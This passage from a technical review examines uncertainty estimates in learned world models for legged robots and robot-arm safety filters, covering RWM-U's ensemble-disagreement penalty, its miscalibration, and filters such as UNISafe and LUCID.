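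With a weight λ of 1, the policy made steady progress in the model and walked well in the test, but halving or doubling λ gave bad results. At 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model but often failed to walk in the test. At 2 or above, it kept so strictly to familiar states that the robot often stood still or made small, useless movements. The predicted return would have been a poor guide to choosing λ, because it was high for policies that could not walk.

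### Results on the real robots

The hardware experiments used both simulated and real data. The simulated data came from training a walking policy with PPO in a physics simulator whose properties varied widely. The real data came from running that policy on the robot with random velocity commands. The collection software rejected any command that would have taken the robot outside a safe rectangle, and sent the robot back towards the centre if it found no acceptable command.

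The table gives normalised scores on the real ANYmal D, on a scale where the data-collecting policy scored 0.79 ± 0.02.

| Simulated transitions | Real transitions | MOPO-PPO's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 | 200,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 | 400,000 | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 | 600,000 | 0.59 ± 0.04 |

The best mixture also beat a policy that PPO had trained online in a carefully tuned simulator, which scored 0.88 ± 0.01, but that margin is small. (The paper gives the total real data collected as about an hour, or 200,000 transitions, which does not match the last two rows.)

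More real data made the policy worse and raised the failure rate. Li, Krause and Hutter attribute this to the narrow range of the real data, which contain few risky movements or falls from which a model could learn what to avoid. Because the total stayed at a million transitions, each added real transition replaced a simulated one, so the decline could come from the narrow real data, the loss of varied simulated data, or both. The experiment also didn't include a policy trained on real data alone. The first version of the paper was subtitled "Learning Robotic Policies without a Physics Simulator", but a physics simulator supplied at least 40% of the data in every mixture. The latest version acknowledges that simulators remain valuable for producing dangerous transitions safely.

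The penalty weight had the same effect on hardware as in simulation. With λ = 0.2, the robots walked unsteadily and often collided with things, although the model had predicted high rewards. With λ = 1 they walked stably, and with λ = 2 they barely moved. This is direct evidence that a policy that exploits a learned model can perform badly on a physical robot, and that a penalty on disagreement can prevent this. It also means that a poorly chosen weight may go unnoticed until the robot falls.

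### Disagreement compared with the actual errors

Li, Krause and Hutter justified the penalty by observing that ensemble disagreement closely followed the trend in prediction error. Singh checked this on their released trained model and on several rebuilt ones. Before any training, the rebuilt model's losses and gradients exactly matched those of the released code, so differences in later results should not come from errors in rebuilding it.

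The original model learned from 6 million transitions, but the released dataset has only 10,000, from ten 20-second episodes of ANYmal D walking on flat ground. Singh cut these into 20 segments of 400 steps, gave the model the first 32 steps of each, and had it predict the rest from the recorded actions.

Over the first 100 steps, ensemble disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the size of the error. It ranked errors better than the step count did, which suggests that the correlation was not just a result of both growing with time. At 100 steps, disagreement also had a higher linear correlation with error (0.68) than the size of the model's predicted movement did (0.40). Neither alternative requires an ensemble, so the extra computation would have been wasted if disagreement had not outperformed them.

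Part of the correlation exists because some rollouts are harder to predict than others. The linear correlation over 368 steps was 0.61, but it fell to 0.42 when Singh removed the average differences between rollouts and between time steps. Disagreement is therefore better at identifying bad rollouts than at identifying the bad moments within a rollout, and a step-by-step penalty depends on identifying those moments.

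The correlation of 0.90 is higher than those Lu and colleagues found on simulated benchmarks, but the test was easier. All the actions came from the policy that collected the data, and none came from a policy optimized in the model, which can exploit errors that the ensemble misses.

Singh tested the size of the disagreement by measuring interval coverage, the share of errors that fall within a given number of predicted standard deviations. If the errors are Gaussian and the predictions calibrated, 68% of errors should fall within one standard deviation and 95% within two. Over 100 steps, only 4.6% of the released model's errors fell within one standard deviation, as predicted by its disagreement. Even one step ahead, only 16% did.

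Coverage may be even lower on new data. The release does not include a record of the model's training data, so the model may have been trained on these ten episodes. When Singh tested the rebuilt ensembles on their own training episodes, the ratio of error to disagreement at 100 steps was about a third lower than on episodes not used in training.

### One trunk for five heads

PETS trains separate networks, but RWM-U's five heads share one recurrent network, or trunk, which holds about 89% of the parameters behind each prediction. If the trunk represents an unfamiliar state like a familiar one, all five heads receive the same misleading summary. The RWM-U paper calls the heads a bootstrap ensemble, which implies resampled data, but the released code for offline training gives them all the same data.

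To estimate the effect, Singh trained five complete models separately and compared them with rebuilt ensembles with a shared trunk. On two unseen episodes, coverage over 100 steps rose from 8.2% to 15.3%, and the ratio of average error to average spread fell from 10.5 to 5.2. About 70% of this improvement came from a wider spread and the rest from more accurate predictions. A larger test over all ten episodes gave a similar gain. But the separate models had 3.5 times as many parameters, and a comparison with equal parameter counts was too small to determine how much of the gain came from removing the shared trunk.

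Separate training still left the disagreement far too small, perhaps because the five models share some of their errors.

### Feeding every head the average prediction

The second cause is how the released evaluation code runs a rollout. At each step it averages the five heads' predictions and feeds the result back to the trunk, so all the heads continue from the same state. Their disagreement at step 100 therefore measures only how much their next-step predictions from that state differ, and leaves out any error the state has already accumulated.

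In the PETS example, the five members predict an average movement of 1.0 per step, with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the true movement is 1.2, the average prediction is off by 2 after ten steps. If each member follows its own predictions, as in TS∞, the standard deviation grows to 1.4 over those steps. If all the members restart from the average at every step, it stays at 0.14, and the error of 2 is about 14 standard deviations.

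Singh tried the first arrangement on the released model without retraining it, and coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This is the largest single improvement achieved without fitting a correction to the errors. Combining the arrangement with five separately trained models gave 60% coverage on the two unseen episodes. A larger test with three models and all ten episodes gave 48%.

The second version of the RWM-U paper claimed that the model effectively propagates uncertainty over long horizons. That claim fails for the rollouts that Singh measured. During policy training, however, the released code makes each simulated robot follow a single ensemble head instead of the average of the heads, and Singh did not measure coverage in that setting.

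### A loss that shrinks the predicted variance

Each head also predicts a standard deviation σ, which is meant to represent noise in the environment. In the released model, the average one-step prediction error is 1,827 times the average σ. Li, Krause and Hutter took the low σ values as a sign that the environment has little randomness, but Singh attributed them to the loss.

Instead of the Gaussian likelihood that PETS uses, the RWM-U code draws a sample from the predicted Gaussian and squares its distance from the recorded value y. On average this gives

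expected loss = (μ − y)² + σ²

A larger σ can only increase the loss, so the best value is zero however noisy the data are.

Singh confirmed this on artificial data whose known noise level varied 25-fold across the inputs. When trained with the RWM-U loss, the same kind of head predicted a σ that was about 22 times too small and almost identical everywhere. When trained with the likelihood, its typical σ was within about 2% of the true level, although the network recovered only part of the variation.

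The penalty uses only the disagreement between the heads' means, not σ, so this fault did not cause the low coverage of 4.6%. Switching the separately trained models to the likelihood loss did not noticeably improve their disagreement either. The fault matters to anyone who reuses the code with MOPO's original penalty, which relies on predicted variance and would be close to zero here. It also means the model can't estimate how much of its error comes from noise. Singh found that only one of ten public codebases with the same kind of variance output offered a similar loss, and only as an option.

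### Rescaling the disagreement by horizon

A simple fix is to multiply the ensemble's disagreement by a number fitted to past errors. Singh fitted the multipliers on nine episodes and tested them on the tenth, holding out each episode in turn. The table shows how often the true value fell within one standard deviation of the released model's prediction, pooled over all steps up to each horizon. The single multiplier is the one fitted to one-step predictions.

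| Steps ahead | No correction | Single multiplier | Separate multiplier for each horizon | Range of the separate multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 6.3 to 6.8 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 50.6% | 68.4% | 10.4 to 12.4 |
| 32 | 7.0% | 37.1% | 68.3% | 16.4 to 18.8 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 26.5% | 68.2% | 28.9 to 31.9 |
| 368 | 3.6% | 21.2% | 68.2% | 40.3 to 43.0 |

The single multiplier fails beyond the first step because the error grows much faster than the disagreement. Separate multipliers restore the coverage of one standard deviation, but at 100 steps two standard deviations still contain only about 84% of errors instead of 95%. Errors beyond two standard deviations are therefore about three times as common as the corrected estimate implies, and a policy has the most to gain from large errors.

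The repair was less reliable on episodes that were not in the model's own training data. With the rebuilt ensembles, coverage averaged 67% at 100 steps, but across models, episodes and horizons, coverage was within ten percentage points of the target in only 72 of 180 checks. Multipliers from one model also failed on another.

### What the wrong scale could do to a policy

If disagreement were too small by the same factor everywhere, tuning λ would compensate. One step ahead, the released model's disagreement must be multiplied by about 6.6 to correct its size. Using the uncorrected disagreement with λ = 1 gives the same penalty as using the corrected disagreement with λ = 0.15, so both would produce the same policy. A successful choice of λ therefore can't be used to judge whether the disagreement is the right size.

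A fixed λ cannot correct a factor that grows with the horizon. Suppose a model error makes a lunge look better by 0.5 units of reward, and a properly scaled penalty for it would be 1. If the unscaled penalty is too small by a factor of 6.6 on the first step, λ must be 6.6 to correct it. Once the factor reaches 31, the same λ gives a penalty of only 0.21, which is less than 0.5, so the lunge looks worthwhile again. Raising λ to 31 would correct the later penalty but make the early one 4.7 times too large, and the robot might hardly move.

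Whether this happens in practice depends on what the penalty has to cover. MOPO's theory penalizes each simulated step only for the new error made at that step, so the penalty need not grow with errors from earlier steps. By that standard, only the shortfall at a single step matters, and λ can compensate for it if it is constant. But nobody has measured the model's new errors deep in a rollout on this robot, which would require placing the robot, or an accurate simulator, in each state the model had predicted. Singh could compare predictions only with the recorded path, and that comparison mixes old and new errors. The growing shortfall is more clearly a problem for other uses of the disagreement, such as stopping a rollout when its accumulated error passes a limit or stating how far the robot may stray from its predicted path.

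Ensemble disagreement can have the wrong scale and still rank rollouts correctly. When Singh corrected the disagreement at each horizon, the ranking of rollouts by total penalty did not change. However, policy optimization also trades off each penalty against a reward, so a penalty with the wrong scale can still lead to the wrong choice.

Scale also matters when a team retrains its model, because a λ that worked with the old model may need new trials with the new one, even on the same robot. The rebuilt ensembles with a shared trunk needed multipliers of 2.6 at one step and 13 at 100 steps, compared with 6.6 and 31 for the released model. For the same size of error, the same λ would therefore penalise a policy about two and a half times as heavily in the rebuilt models. In the RWM-U experiments, doubling a good λ made the robot stand still.

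Singh trained no policy, so these effects remain untested. The measurements cover one robot, one gait and one small dataset. The released code may also differ from the code that produced the published results, because the first author told Singh that the release is several revisions removed from the set-up that trained the model. Singh also wanted to compare the penalty with the error in the model's predicted return, which would not have required a new policy, but the released data omit the velocity commands on which the reward depends.

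## Image-based world models and uncertainty as a safety check

RWM-U's model receives joint positions, speeds and torques, which describe the robot's body directly. A robot that handles objects often has to work from camera images, so its model must learn its own description of the scene. Researchers have built safety filters on such models. A filter overrides individual actions without changing the policy, so it can respond to high uncertainty by blocking an action instead of lowering the reward.

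### Predicting in a learned representation

A latent world model has three parts. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a decoder turns latent states back into images. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) notes that each part can fail separately on unfamiliar input, and that later parts amplify errors from earlier ones.

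Most of the models in this section are recurrent state-space models, the type that the Dreamer algorithms use. While the robot is operating, the model predicts the next latent state, and the encoder corrects the prediction when the next image arrives. A simulated rollout has no new images, so the model bases each prediction on the previous, uncorrected one.

Disagreement is harder to measure in image-based world models because the representation is also learned. Separately trained world models would each learn a different representation, so their predictions could not be compared directly. Several dynamics models could share an encoder, but the representation they predict would keep changing during training. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, freeze a trained world model and fit a separate ensemble of small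 networks to its latent transitions. In their simulated robot-arm task, the world model compresses two images from nearly 100,000 numbers to 1,536, and the ensemble has five members.

They measure disagreement with the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of the mixture. If all members predict the same variance σ² in one dimension, it reduces to

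u = −log[average over all i, j of exp(−(μᵢ − μⱼ)² / (4σ²))]

For the five ensemble members in the PETS example, u is 0.21 near the data and 1.61 far from it. It can't exceed log 5 (about 1.61) because it stops growing once the predictions no longer overlap. The measure therefore works better as an alarm than as a penalty that has to match the size of the error. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not accurately reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

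### Reachability analysis

The UNISafe system uses reachability analysis to decide when to intervene. This method from control theory finds the states from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car that needs 15 metres to stop cannot avoid hitting a wall 10 metres ahead, so a safety filter has to intervene before the car gets that close.

The analysis starts with a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if latent state z is a failure, such as a toppled tower. UNISafe learns this margin from recordings in which each moment is labelled as safe or failed. The value of a state is then

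V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

where z′ is the state that action a leads to. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it does its best to stay safe. If the best available path has margins of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, V is 0.3. If every path eventually reaches a negative margin, V is negative too. A Q-value adds up rewards, so a large later reward can compensate for a brief danger, but nothing later on a path can raise its lowest margin.

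An actor-critic algorithm learns V inside the world model, with a small discount to help training converge. It also learns a fallback policy that picks the safest action. When the task policy proposes an action, the filter predicts the next latent state and allows the action if V at that state is above a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The task policy can be a neural network or a person with a joystick.

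### High uncertainty as a failure

This kind of filter fails if the world model predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action. Seo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated car and a forbidden region that never appears in the training data. When the car drives into the region, the model next predicts that it is in a safe, familiar spot elsewhere.

UNISafe therefore treats a highly uncertain transition as a failure, whatever state the model predicts:

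margin = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the uncertainty threshold and κ a positive constant. Suppose ℓ is 0.6, κ is 1 and ε is 1. With the disagreement of 0.21 from the example, the margin stays at 0.6, but with 1.61 it falls to −0.61. This resembles the HALT state in MOReL. Reachability analysis then carries the negative margin back to earlier states, so the filter can intervene before the robot reaches a point where every action is uncertain. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, an extended version stops the robot and leaves the decision to a person.

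Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to control how often the alarm goes off on familiar data. For one robot-arm task they had 100 such recordings:

1. For each recording, find the level that 95% of its disagreement values stay below.
2. Sort the 100 levels and take the 96th smallest as ε.

With probability at least 95%, a new run from the same distribution will then have at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

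In the car task, where the true answer can be computed, the calibrated filter correctly identified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones, although all 1,000 training drives had avoided the forbidden region. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states identified to 43%. MOPO's measure, the largest predicted variance, identified 88% of unsafe states and 78% of safe ones. A method that checked only whether the predicted latent state was familiar identified 56% of unsafe states, because the model often predicts familiar states after unfamiliar actions.

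The benefit of the uncertainty check depended on the data. With 1,000 expert drives and 50 random ones around a central obstacle, a filter without the check classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 5% for UNISafe. From 181 difficult starting positions, UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of runs, compared with 63% for the other filter. With 500 random drives, which included many more failures, the two filters were equally accurate. Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, which a robot with only a camera could not do.

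### UNISafe on a robot arm

The larger simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, and each filter supervised the same task policy from 1,000 starting conditions. The table gives percentages. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions overridden |
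|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Trained with COMBO's loss | 47 | 41 | 12 | 55 |
| UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| UNISafe with MOPO's measure | 64 | 25 | 11 | 39 |
| UNISafe with variance of the members' means | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but still failed in a fifth of runs. The simplest measure of disagreement, the variance of the members' means, led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but more than a quarter of its runs were unfinished. COMBO's loss did not reduce failures. Seo and colleagues explain that lowering the values directly also shifts the boundary between safe and unsafe, which a filter must locate accurately.

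They also trained a task policy with LOMPO, which subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward much as MOPO does. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% when the blocks' size, weight and friction varied. Adding UNISafe reduced these figures to 26% and 36%. The LOMPO policy used only one penalty weight, 0.5, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Without any penalty, the policy did nothing useful.

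In a hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to pull a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data comprised 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 runs without contact. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse. It collapsed again in 82% of replays with a filter that accounted only for recorded failures, and in 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that UNISafe can prevent failures on a real robot. But because every replayed sequence had failed, the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would disrupt a successful one. The tower's layout also varied only slightly.

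### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

UNISafe's value function learns from rollouts of up to 30 steps, and its warnings depend on disagreement staying informative throughout those rollouts. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found in *Biased Dreams* that disagreement may not stay informative in Dreamer-type models. They trained agents from images on four DeepMind Control Suite tasks (swinging up a pole, and running or hopping with three different bodies), with five random seeds per task. They repeated this for two versions of the world model, one with continuous latent states and one with partly discrete ones.

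For each trained agent, the researchers used ensemble disagreement to select ten familiar and ten unfamiliar starting states, then ran ten 50-step rollouts from each state. In one set of rollouts, new images corrected the latent state at every step, while in the other, the model ran on its own predictions, as it does when Dreamer trains a policy. An extra decoder translated the latent states into body positions, so the researchers could run the same actions in the simulator and measure the physical error. Adding this decoder barely affected how well the agents learned.

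When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar states stayed accurate, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank. Without images, the physical error grew from both kinds of starting state, but disagreement did not rise with it. Disagreement stayed low when the model started from familiar states. When it started from unfamiliar ones, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to the same low level, even though the error remained high.

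Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the model's transitions pull a rollout towards latent states that are common in the training data. Suppose these familiar states lie near 0, the robot stays at 10, and the model's prediction starts at 10 but moves halfway to 0 at every step. After five steps the prediction is 0.3. If disagreement is a tenth of the prediction's distance from 0, it has fallen from 1 to 0.03, while the error has grown from 0 to 9.7.

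In rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per agent, the models also consistently overestimated the reward when running on their own predictions, but predicted it accurately when given new images. The agents were already skilled, so the familiar states were probably ones in which they were doing well. If a rollout drifted from a stumble back to a familiar run, for example, the model would predict the reward for running.

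For contrast, Berger and colleagues examined Infoprop's ensemble, which predicts the physical state of the half-cheetah. From an unfamiliar state, its rollout became unstable, and error and disagreement rose together. A model of physical states can therefore fail visibly where a latent one produces a plausible rollout. This comparison is the weakest part of the study because it relies on two-dimensional plots of a few selected rollouts, and the researchers describe the attractor as an observation and not a definitive finding. Choosing starting states for their extreme disagreement may also explain some of the later fall in disagreement, but not why error grew from familiar states while disagreement stayed flat.

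### Disagreement near the data and away from it

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* tested disagreement in a different type of model. Five separately trained predictors shared a frozen image encoder, so their predictions were directly comparable. The simulated cheetah acted for five steps, and the paper compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in the predicted image features. The rank correlation was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when they were random, with a 95% interval that included zero.

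A further experiment separately varied how unfamiliar the starting situation and the actions were. The correlation weakened as either became less familiar, so disagreement was least informative on unfamiliar transitions, the ones a safety filter most needs to detect. The predictions also moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, as in *Biased Dreams*, but they did not show the full pattern defined in advance as evidence of an attractor.

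One possible remedy is to add a measure of distance from the data, as SUMO does for physical states. An equal mix of the two measures slightly improved the ranking in the world model the study designed it for, but lowered the rank correlation in two other types, from 0.776 to 0.756 in one and from 0.417 to 0.388 in the other.

Safety filters also have to compare actions, and the study found that some models do this badly. Three world models of another type could represent the cheetah's current speed, but their predictions of how changing an action would affect its speed five steps later were worse than predicting no effect. Five predictors of the first type did not fail as badly, though none was fully accurate.

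### One-step checks and whole rollouts

As in RWM-U's evaluation rollouts, low disagreement at step 50 means only that the ensemble members make similar predictions for the next transition from the predicted state, which may be far from the real one. In *Biased Dreams*, disagreement worked reasonably well as a one-step signal. Starting states it marked as unfamiliar also had larger initial errors, but it failed as a measure of the error accumulated over the rollout.

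UNISafe uses both kinds of prediction. While the robot operates, the filter encodes a new image before each decision and checks the uncertainty of one proposed action, so errors don't build up from one decision to the next. But the value function V comes from long rollouts without images, and such a rollout might approach a collapse and then drift back to a familiar, stable tower. V still counts this path as a failure if disagreement crosses the threshold at any step. If disagreement never crosses it, V treats the dangerous action as safe, and the one-step check may not catch the mistake.

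The second case is plausible, because *Biased Dreams* found that error grew while disagreement stayed low when predictions started from familiar states. But nobody has shown that this drift causes a safety filter to fail. Berger and colleagues did not train a filter, and Seo and colleagues did not measure drift in their models. UNISafe's remaining failures could also come from an inaccurate margin, a poorly trained fallback policy or ordinary prediction errors.

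*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) presents a model that learns to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted state and compounds it from step to step over the rollout. In tests on four world models, this estimate identified drifting rollouts on which 17 other uncertainty measures barely changed or moved in the wrong direction.

### Adjusting the filter to observed errors

A robot in operation has evidence that a simulated rollout lacks, because it soon sees what its action did. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image:

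e = ‖z − ẑ‖

Their filter then takes the lowest value of V among all latent states within a radius q of its next prediction. The radius is a quantile of past errors. The filter raises this quantile when an error exceeds the radius and lowers it slightly when one does not, with a target of 20% of errors falling outside. A cap based on held-out recordings keeps the radius from growing so large that the filter rejects everything.

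In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. UNISafe's ensemble disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble had learned only the normal dynamics, so its members agreed on a wrong prediction. The observed error rose sharply, and the new filter steered the car away in time. UNISafe's failure differs from the drift in *Biased Dreams* because the environment had changed and the model was wrong from the first step.

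In a hardware experiment, a Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal tested four filters in 480 runs that replayed successful and failed recordings. When the arm jerked the dustpan, UNISafe flagged the action as unfamiliar and prevented many failures, as did the new filter. When the world model received images that were ten frames (two-thirds of a second) old, the new filter rescued twice as many failed runs as the best of the others. In a simulated task with similar disruptions, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but it often stalled because it classified so many situations as unfamiliar.

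The method's formal guarantee is weak. With the hardware settings, and assuming that a new run resembles the calibration runs, the probability is at least 75% that the error exceeds the radius in no more than

0.45 + 17/T

of a run's T steps. For a run of 100 steps, that is 62%. The filter also has to observe an error before it can respond, so it gives little protection if the first bad prediction leads straight to an accident. And it can observe only errors that appear in the latent state. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out, a filter can distinguish only what the encoder keeps.

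### Training against plausible bad outcomes

The other response is to prepare the filter for bad outcomes before deployment. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg or flip it, depending on how oily the spatula is, which the camera can't show. A filter that averages over the outcomes may classify the movement as safe.

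Their method, LUCID, trains the filter against an adversary that alters the world model's predictions, much as RAMBO trains a policy against its model:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of min over f of E[V(z′)]}

The adversary chooses f, the distribution of the next latent state z′. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between f and the model's prediction must stay within a threshold, and the states f produces must resemble those in the training data. Conformal prediction sets the thresholds for both limits, but training enforces them only through penalties.

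Seo and Bajcsy tested LUCID on a simulated arm that tilts one block so that another slides onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs in one version and were fixed in the other. The table gives the percentages of successes and failures.

| Filter | Varied: success | Varied: failure | Fixed: success | Fixed: failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 54 | 43 | 56 |
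| Average outcome | 45 | 54 | 60 | 39 |
| Adversary without the familiarity limit | 0 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| LUCID | 73 | 19 | 81 | 18 |

Without the familiarity limit, the adversary generated physically impossible accidents, for example with a falling block. With the resulting filter, the task never succeeded, and safety failures still occurred in 43% of runs with varied physics. Extreme pessimism therefore did not ensure safety, perhaps because the fallback policy had learned to avoid imaginary accidents.

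In another test, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 physical settings each. With LUCID, 77 demonstrations avoided failure in every setting, compared with 11 for the filter based on average outcomes. But only 34% of the runs completed the task, about the same as without a filter, and most of the prevented failures became unfinished runs.

On the real egg task, with three different spatula surfaces, LUCID reduced failures from 44% to 13%. The researchers also used the adversary to choose among actions proposed by a large pretrained policy, picking the one with the best result under bad but plausible conditions. Success rose from 7 of 20 trials to 14 of 20.

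LUCID mainly protects against outcomes to which the world model already assigns some probability. It can't account for outcomes the model never learned to represent, which UNISafe's disagreement check is meant to catch. The familiarity limit can also fail if the model drifts, because a predicted state can closely resemble the training data and still be far from the robot's actual state.
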